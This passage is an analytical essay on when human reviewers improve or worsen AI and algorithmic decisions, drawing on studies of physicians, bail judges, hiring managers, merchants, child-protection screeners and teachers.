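Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to do better by redesigning how physicians and AI work together. They set up GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the physician, then compare the two analyses and point out agreements, disagreements and weaknesses in both. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Two other physicians graded the answers without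 knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the physician's answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements clearly helped the physicians, and the order made no clear difference to the overall score. Neither arrangement beat the AI alone. The gap between the AI and the physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance, but this is weak evidence that the physicians did no harm, because the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points between the two arrangements. It could easily have missed a loss of 2 to 5 points against the AI.

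Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%. The AI therefore sometimes made physicians' answers worse, but these figures don't measure how often physicians made the AI's answers worse.

Physicians using AI still scored higher in this trial than in a 2024 trial by some of the same researchers, which used the same cases and scoring. In the earlier trial, physicians had an ordinary version of the language model. They did not score significantly better with it than without it, and they scored significantly worse than the model alone. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the physicians' gain. This seems plausible, but they did not randomly assign physicians to the old or new design, and physicians may have become more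 used to such tools between the trials.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), a smaller comparison of treatment decisions, also found little difference between AI alone and physicians with AI. Over five cases, AI alone averaged 33.8, physicians with AI 33.6 and physicians alone 29.0. With only five AI answers to compare, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

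Physicians can also clearly improve what an AI writes. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that a physician had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, because the task was writing and the AI was not better than the physicians. Revising a draft also differs from approving a yes-or-no decision, because a physician can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite a bad sentence, whereas an override replaces the whole decision.

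Physicians' opinions may therefore be useful even where their overrides are not. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that combined answers from physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. In simulations, groups that mixed physicians and models gave more accurate diagnoses than groups of either alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this is because people and models make systematically different errors. The researchers collected the answers separately and combined them by a rule, so no physician overrode the AI or had to decide when to trust it.

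This suggests that much of the loss in other experiments comes from how people use what they know. But such a rule doesn't always work. Shi and colleagues' attempts to choose between people and models based on their confidence failed. The rule also requires several people to answer each case from scratch, which takes far more work than having one person approve it.

### The case that physicians will make better AI worse

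In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving and physicians who rely on it may lose skill. They conclude that having physicians correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", since people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. They think AI will be ready to work alone on some, maybe many, of these tasks by 2030.

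Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies comparing AI with physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a third, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations and preferred Google's AMIE to human physicians at taking a medical history.

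These studies compare AI with physicians, so they support only the first half of the argument. The second half, that physicians make a better AI worse, depends mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies. An AI that is right 60% of the time also makes many errors that a physician could correct. For yes-or-no decisions, its break-even ratio would be only 1.5. A physician can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, but someone modestly skilled at spotting errors might well improve the AI's answers.

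The essay gives two reasons why physicians would do harm. One is loss of skill, for which the colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence. The other is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The essay reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. But Sele and Chugunova's participants preferred the algorithm, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions too often. Of these two errors, only too much distrust can make the final result less accurate than the AI alone.

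In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it can also introduce errors, and that their changes become more likely to be mistakes as AI gets better. This is right if physicians keep overriding at the same rate, but a physician who overrides only on very strong evidence can still improve the results.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the prediction. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, which provides primary care online. His son Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and says he founded it to prove that AI could outperform people at the core intellectual work of medicine. Their financial interest is a reason to check how far each study supports the argument, though not a reason to dismiss it.

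The essay itself lists several problems with the evidence. Most of it comes from simulated cases, partly because current rules on liability, approval and payment make it hard to test AI alone on patients. In a few recent studies, physicians matched or beat the AI, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with unusual features. Language models also remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail.

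### Replies from physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA) disagrees with the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The AMA's new framework makes physicians responsible for fitting decisions to a patient's circumstances and goals. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' decisions, not replace them. These claims about what medicine is and who should be responsible for it could be true even if physicians' overrides lower diagnostic accuracy, so they don't address the essay's empirical claim.

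Another critic, the cardiologist Eric Topol, pointed out that the studies did not take place in real medical practice, and called the claim that AI may outperform doctors unproven. *Beyond autonomy* notes that AMIE, for example, worked only through text, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for outcomes.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji argues that even an AI that is better at measurable tasks may not make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The AI only assisted clinicians, so the trial doesn't show how AI alone would have done, but it does show that measured performance can improve without improving patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140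 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Ranji's objection therefore applies equally to evidence for and against physician review.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI works reliably only on common cases and fails on rare ones that its training data barely covered. For example, software that detects wrist fractures can make serious errors with children, whose growing bones look different. If errors cluster this way, a physician who recognises an unusual patient has good reason to look more closely. Toma and Yusupov also argue that a model built on population statistics can't provide certainty about an individual patient. That is true, but physicians can't either, so this limit gives no reason to prefer the physician's answer when the two disagree.

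### From 73% to 99%

The experiments with known AI accuracy mostly used systems that made many more errors than the one in the running example. The AI in the bird task was wrong 27% of the time and o3 got 40% of complex cases wrong, so the participants' task was quite different from finding one error in 100 decisions. We can't simply extend the trend to more accurate systems, because people may defer more readily as the AI improves, which would reduce the damage from bad overrides.

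Even the successful result with birds doesn't show whether the same people would help a 99% accurate system. Per 100 pictures, they might have corrected 17 errors and spoiled no right answers, or corrected 20 and spoiled three. Both give 90% accuracy. Now suppose that they reviewed 100,000 yes-or-no decisions with 1,000 errors at the same rates:

| | Corrected 17, spoiled 0 | Corrected 20, spoiled 3 |
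|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 63% | 74% |
| False override rate | 0% | 4.1% |
| Errors corrected | 630 | 741 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 4,068 |
| Final accuracy | 99.6% | 95.7% |

A difference in the rate of false overrides that was too small to see in the original result decides whether review helps or does great harm, so an experiment on a highly accurate system has to measure that rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Small losses in accuracy also matter more for such a system. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between the AI and the better group was two points. If physicians lowered the accuracy of a 99% accurate system by that much, they would triple its error rate, from 1% to 3%.

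Experiments on whether people improve a highly accurate AI's decisions are hard to run because the AI makes so few errors. If 100 participants each reviewed 30 decisions by a 99% accurate AI, they would see only about 30 errors between them. If they caught half, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Researchers can add more errors, but people behave differently when errors are more common, as the low-prevalence experiments show. Researchers can also study records of real overrides, which cover many more decisions but often don't reliably show which decisions were correct.

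Rare severe errors are even harder to study. If a dangerous error occurs once in 100,000 decisions, an experiment with 3,000 decisions has only about a 3% chance of containing one. Average accuracy could therefore fall with review even if reviewers would have stopped that error, or rise even if they would have let it through. Everett and colleagues write that judging the safety of a tool like theirs requires estimates of how often things go wrong and how badly. Studies of human review of a 99% accurate system therefore need to test people on the particular errors that could do serious harm, and report those results separately from average accuracy.

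## What overrides did in courts, hiring, retail and child protection

Courts, employers and public agencies have used algorithmic recommendations for years, but researchers who study the overrides can't check every decision against a right answer, as they can in laboratory experiments. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because people's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

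Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) commit a new offence or miss a court date. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, but the judge released only 68 of them, and 8 of those 68 committed an offence or missed court. The judge kept the other 12 in jail, so we don't know what they would have done if released. The algorithm's rate would be 10% if none of the 12 would have committed an offence or missed court, and 25% if all of them would have, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm.

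When an override blocks an action, the reviewer also can't see what the action would have led to. A physician who refuses a prescription renewal, for example, doesn't see what the drug would have done. Reviewers therefore learn much more about the errors they let through than about the good decisions they stopped.

### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around the problem for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts like a defendant's age at first arrest and number of pending charges. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. The data cover 37,855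 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. *Misconduct* here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

A judge may override because she wants to release more or fewer people than the algorithm does, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. Or she may disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests whether she predicts better than the algorithm, so the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does. If she releases 80%, her rival is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The comparison has three steps:

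1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and estimate how many people at or below it would commit misconduct if all of them went free. A judge who released every one of them would supply the answer, because judges work rotating shifts and get similar defendants. The researchers plotted the share of these people that each judge released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
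2. Repeat this for other cutoffs. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%. At 84.5%, the share that the algorithm actually recommended releasing, the estimate is 13.8%.
3. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's own rate, then estimate how many judges are truly above or below the algorithm. This last part needs a statistical correction, because chance alone would put some judges on the wrong side.

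Without the random element in how cases reach judges, we could learn almost nothing from the records about how judges compare with the algorithm. When the researchers assumed first the best and then the worst about how every detained defendant would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Misconduct among released defendants was an estimated 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These shares are rough, with standard errors of 6 percentage points for the 90% and 14 for the 70%.

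One result, that the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released, is hard to believe and rests on an imprecise estimate. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everybody had been released is only 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. But given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the 9% could be anything from zero to about 20%.

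The method's weakest point is that the researchers extended the line beyond what most judges did. As a check, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the best and worst assumptions about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result was similar when they counted only new arrests, counted only violent ones, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

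### What the better judges did

The records were too noisy to identify the best 10% of judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from all the others. Defendants' misconduct was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's rate in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar risk scores, so a court could not have identified its better judges by counting overrides. The two groups also didn't clearly differ in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. But former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

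The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Most of this information came from a written report, because judges generally decided before the hearing, a video call of less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose report listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

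The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. If the weaker judges had followed the model of their decisions, their misconduct rate would have been about 0.7 points above the algorithm's instead of 3.5. So most of the gap came from decisions that didn't follow any consistent pattern in those facts. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them.

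Some of the inconsistency came from judges reacting to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer people over the next four shifts, by 5.6 percentage points, but the better judges did not. Usually a different judge had released that defendant. Across all judges, people released after such a case committed misconduct about as often as those released before it, so the extra detentions brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

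The better judges may also have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they set. They more often required drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges more often demanded money. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the better judges may have been better at managing the people they released as well as at choosing them. That would still be a good reason to keep those judges, but it wouldn't be evidence that they predicted better than the algorithm.

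### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers also have incomplete data on outcomes, since they see only how the people they hire perform. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

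After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This matters because half of new workers leave within 99 days, and they spend their first weeks in paid training. Workers the test had rated green stayed longer than those rated yellow, who stayed longer than those rated red.

For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired. They then divided the manager's total by the largest number of exceptions possible. If three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each makes two exceptions, because two greens went unhired. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her rate is 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

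In the hiring study, managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. If managers had overruled it only when they knew something important about an applicant, those who did so more often should have made better hires. The study concludes that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error, and not only because they had better information.

For the roughly one quarter of workers with data on output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it. This suggests managers weren't choosing people who would work faster but leave earlier. A bigger problem is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, she would appear to have overruled the test. Unpopular workplaces would probably get more refusals and also lose workers sooner, which could produce the same pattern without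 any bad judgment by managers. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Even if the conclusion is right, it is about managers who made many exceptions compared with those who made few, so it doesn't show that making none is best. A manager who overrules the test once a year because an applicant has done the same job brilliantly before may well be right.

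### Merchants and new products

Retailers can test an algorithm's choices and an employee's choices on comparable products and compare the profits. In a 2020 field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, merchants could override a retailer's data-driven tool. Their overrides lowered profit overall but raised it for growth-stage products, which had little sales history.

This fits the earlier proof by Chen and colleagues that a manager's rule of thumb usually stops helping as an algorithm learns from more data. The tool has plenty of data on a product that has sold for ten years. For a new product, it must predict from a few months of sales, while a merchant may know that customers have started asking for it.

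The merchant result is easier to act on than the one about judges. A court needs thousands of cases to estimate which judges override well, and even then it can't be sure about any one judge. A retailer knows a product's age before anyone makes a decision, so it could let merchants override the tool only for new products.

### A child-protection score with missing data

The strongest field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 screeners have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from government records about the children and adults involved, including records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. When the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is among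 the highest, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had returned zeros for things that were on record, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

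Screeners had the details of the call, which the tool didn't use, so they could compare its score with an independent source. They could also check the government records themselves. If the tool had counted zero earlier cases for a family that had several, the screener could find those cases in the file.

The result has limits. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, so many of the errors were small. A score was counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated from the right data, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to a particular family. If screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, their catch rate was higher than their false override rate, but that doesn't show that their overrides improved accuracy. The catch rate was also higher in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where overrides lowered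 accuracy.

With no human in the process, the tool would have applied every wrong score until somebody noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a risk of full automation. An automatic check for an unusual number of zeros might have caught the fault sooner, but only if someone had thought to build one.

### Teachers who corrected a wrong grade

A visible fault doesn't guarantee that people will fix it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. A list next to it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right score by counting. For some it was 8, which made the 5 too harsh. For others it was 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other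 half that an algorithm had. Each teacher then entered the grade that they thought the work deserved. The table shows how far these grades were from the right score, on average:

| | Score attributed to a colleague | Score attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger. When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points.

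The amount of error left in all four groups matters more than the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. The groups' average errors were 46% to 64% of that, even though the correct answers were marked on the page. Some teachers may have had their own ideas about what a half-correct exercise deserves, but many seem to have started from the 5 and moved only part of the way toward the correct score.

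Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers were asked what they thought of the grader only after giving their own grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

Which errors people correct may depend on the setting. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low for violent offences and to discount those that were too high. So reviewers may not catch errors in both directions equally well, and an average catch rate would not show the difference.

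### When an override is likely to help

The successful overrides have a few things in common, most importantly that the person had information that the algorithm lacked. Call screeners knew what the caller had said, and the better judges used facts that the algorithm didn't use. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) likewise found that radiologists in an experiment did better when given extra information about the patient but not, on average, when given an AI's prediction.

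But the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones, and using them made their decisions worse. More information helps only people who know how much weight to give it. Before letting reviewers override the algorithm because of, say, a missing telephone number, an organisation should check whether people without telephone numbers behave differently. If they do, it could also add that fact to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for the information the better judges used.

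Overrides also seem more useful when a case is new or conditions have changed, as with the merchants' new products. But people also see change where there is none. The weaker judges reacted to a violent arrest as if it told them something about the next defendant. A reviewer who can name what has changed and explain why the algorithm wouldn't know about it has a much stronger reason to override than one who just feels that this case is different.

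A visible fault in the data is perhaps the clearest reason to override an AI. If the record says that a patient weighs 7 kilograms and the physician sees a 70-kilogram adult, the physician can tell that the AI's dose is wrong without being better at prescribing. But people sometimes correct only part of such an error, as the Greek teachers did. It may help to have them work out the answer from the facts instead of adjusting the one they were given.

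People also need to find out how their earlier overrides turned out, which is hard when some outcomes can't be observed. A judge hears about the people she released who went on to commit crimes, but can't find out which of the people she detained would not have. If she learns from this feedback alone, she will become stricter whether or not she was too lenient before. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who committed misconduct. I think this would help only if judges also saw how many similar defendants caused no trouble, and an estimate of how the people they detained would have behaved.

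Such records can also show who should have the power to override. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half. Each additional point of predicted misconduct in the first half was associated with about 0.7 points in the second. An organisation with enough cases could restrict overrides to people who are good at them, or train the others. With a few hundred cases per person, however, it would often mistake luck for skill.

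### Weaker algorithms and other aims

All of these algorithms were much less accurate than the one in the running example. Angelova and colleagues' estimates imply that about 14% of the people whom the bail algorithm recommended releasing, and only about 20% of those whom it recommended detaining, would have committed misconduct. If a right decision means detaining exactly the people who would otherwise commit misconduct, the algorithm was right about 76% of the time, and its break-even ratio was only about 3. (Releasing everyone would have been right 85% of the time, so accuracy is also a poor measure here. A court may reasonably detain someone who has a 20% chance of committing a serious crime.)

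The algorithm made many errors that the judges could have corrected, but most judges still made the results worse. They overrode 18% of its recommendations. If they overrode a 99% accurate system at the same rate, at most one override in 18 could be right, and accuracy would fall to 83% or lower. They would presumably override a much better system less often, but the rate would have to be far lower to avoid reducing accuracy.

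Still, these results may not apply to medical AI or coding agents. Bail, hiring and child-protection algorithms predict what people will do, and nobody can predict that with 99% accuracy from a few facts about their past. A reviewer can often check whether a dose or a piece of code is right before it takes effect. That should make good overrides easier, although the errors that remain in a very accurate system may be much harder to see.

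An override that looks like a mistake may serve an aim that the algorithm wasn't designed for. Judges in the bail study were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to score them on that. But a judge may also worry about being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations alone made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Call screeners have more freedom, and may decide against an investigation because the county has just completed one, even if the tool's risk score is accurate.

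Several of the Greek teachers made the same point about grades, writing that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. If a teacher raises that child's grade, comparing it with the "right" score doesn't tell us whether the override was a good one, because the teacher wasn't trying to measure her work more accurately.

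## Changing what the reviewer sees and when

An organisation can hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own, so that they don't start from a wrong answer, as many of the Greek teachers seem to have done. Researchers call this *independent first judgment* a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on advice. But reviewers still have to decide which answer to believe once they see the AI's.

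### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried this with an AI that got progressively worse. They told 48 participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI classified 90% of the recordings correctly in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally none. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

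Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they must have corrected some of its errors. But they did worse than people who had not yet seen the AI's answer. Those people's accuracy showed no clear decline over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain much of the drop.

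Making an independent judgment first didn't help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, this gap could be due to chance.

Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, participants' accuracy there, 58%, is also the rate at which they caught its errors. The first block, where the AI made one error, gives a range for false overrides. If participants always missed that error, they must have overridden about 9.5% of the AI's right answers to end up at 81% accuracy. If they always caught it, they must have overridden about 21%. At the lower rate, people reviewing 100,000 decisions by a 99% accurate AI would overturn about 9,400 right ones and correct at most 1,000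 wrong ones.

Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. People who answered first were no better at noticing. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell even though those answers were about as accurate as before, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

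If so, the physicians drew a sensible conclusion from bad information. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should think the AI is 86% likely to be right. Answering first shows her that she disagrees with the AI, but it gives her no reason to think the AI is the one that is wrong.

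The number of disagreements is much more informative. This physician should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, and with an AI that is always wrong on about eight. A program that logged her first answers could raise an alarm within a single block. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. An independent first judgment may therefore be more useful to the organisation, as a record, than to the physician who makes it.

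The experiment has several limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, although experience made no difference to the results. They had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a physician in a clinic could examine the patient or order a test. The AI broke down within 40 cases and always in the same order, whereas a real fault would often be slower and subtler, which should make it harder to notice. The last block combined total failure with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell how participants would have reacted to either alone. We can also learn little from the experiment about how people catch the rare errors of a system that is working normally.

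### A first or a second opinion

Everett and colleagues' trial was more encouraging about working with AI, but it didn't support having physicians answer first. Overall scores were similar whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI's analysis, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This makes sense if the AI was usually better than the physicians, because being drawn towards its answer would then help more often than hurt.

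Answering first also made the AI's analysis less independent. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with the case, and GPT-4 partly repeated those answers despite instructions to analyse the case separately. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. A designer could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

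The main difference between the two studies is that GPT-4 worked well throughout the trial. It outscored the unaided physicians, so they gained by moving towards its answers, whereas the heart-sound participants lost accuracy by moving towards an AI that was failing. Everett and colleagues never made their AI break down, so we don't know whether their physicians would have noticed a failure.

The physicians in the trial also had more information than the heart-sound participants, who saw only "normal" or "abnormal". The physicians saw a comparison of both analyses with arguments for and against each diagnosis. They could also check the AI's claims against a written case, which is more definite evidence than a murmur someone thinks they heard. One physician noticed that GPT-4's analysis included a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold.

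The value of an independent first judgment also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Reviewers with this level of accuracy would often disagree with a correct AI, and their first answers would give them little reason to overrule it.

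### Who decides when they disagree

In the tie-breaking scheme in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer makes the final decision. For a yes-or-no question, two people must therefore independently reject the AI's answer to overturn it.

If each person is right with probability $p$ and all errors are independent, the catch rate is $p^2$ and the false override rate is $(1-p)^2$. Review therefore improves accuracy if

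$$\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With a 99% accurate AI, each of the two people has to be right more than about 91% of the time. A single reviewer who overrode the AI at every disagreement would have to be right more than 99% of the time. With a 99.9% accurate AI, the thresholds are about 97% for each of the two people and 99.9% for the single reviewer.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They simulated it by combining answers people had given without AI advice. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the advice came with explanations, the procedure did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results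 all came from the fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time.

The procedure needs a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and that person's skill strongly affects the results. The procedure beat plain AI advice by 6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the best third of performers, but did slightly worse than plain advice when the tie-breaker came from the worst third. A clinic could therefore have junior physicians answer first and reserve its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

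The gain comes from how the two arrangements settle disagreements:

| After the first person disagreed with the AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That person saw the AI's answer and ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without AI advice, was right | 71% | 47% |

People who had already answered tended to keep their answer whether or not it was right. A second person had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI much more often. They accepted more of the AI's errors but overrode far fewer of its correct answers, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

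An approach can outperform AI advice without outperforming the AI alone. By these averages, in every 100 decisions the second person would correct about six of the AI's errors and change about six of its right answers to wrong ones, so the final accuracy would be close to the AI's. This is a rough estimate, because averages from ten different datasets don't combine exactly.

In the running example, suppose that the first person is the 95% accurate physician from earlier, who is right in 950 of her 5,900 disagreements with the AI. The result then depends on who settles them:

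| Who settles the disagreements | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, at the rates in the datasets | 760 | 3,267 | 96.5% |
| Second person, at the rates in the datasets | 447 | 1,436 | 98.0% |
| Second person, 95% accurate with independent errors | 903 | 248 | 99.7% |

The first two rows are probably too pessimistic, because people would defer more often to an AI they knew was 99% accurate, and many people in the datasets were less skilled than this reviewer. The third row is probably too optimistic, because people in the datasets often got the same cases wrong, so a second opinion helped less than it would have if their mistakes were independent. An organisation can find out which row it is closer to by having two people answer the same few hundred cases separately and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

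The tie-breakers in the simulation also didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A physician who knows that a colleague and an AI reached different conclusions may guess which answer came from the AI, and then she again has to decide how much to trust it. The procedure also takes a lot of work, since the first person in the example has to work through all 100,000 cases without help before anyone looks at the 5,900 disagreements.

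### Explanations and evidence

An organisation that shows reviewers the AI's answer can also choose what to show with it, usually an explanation meant to help them spot bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased blind trust in the AI, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that they rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

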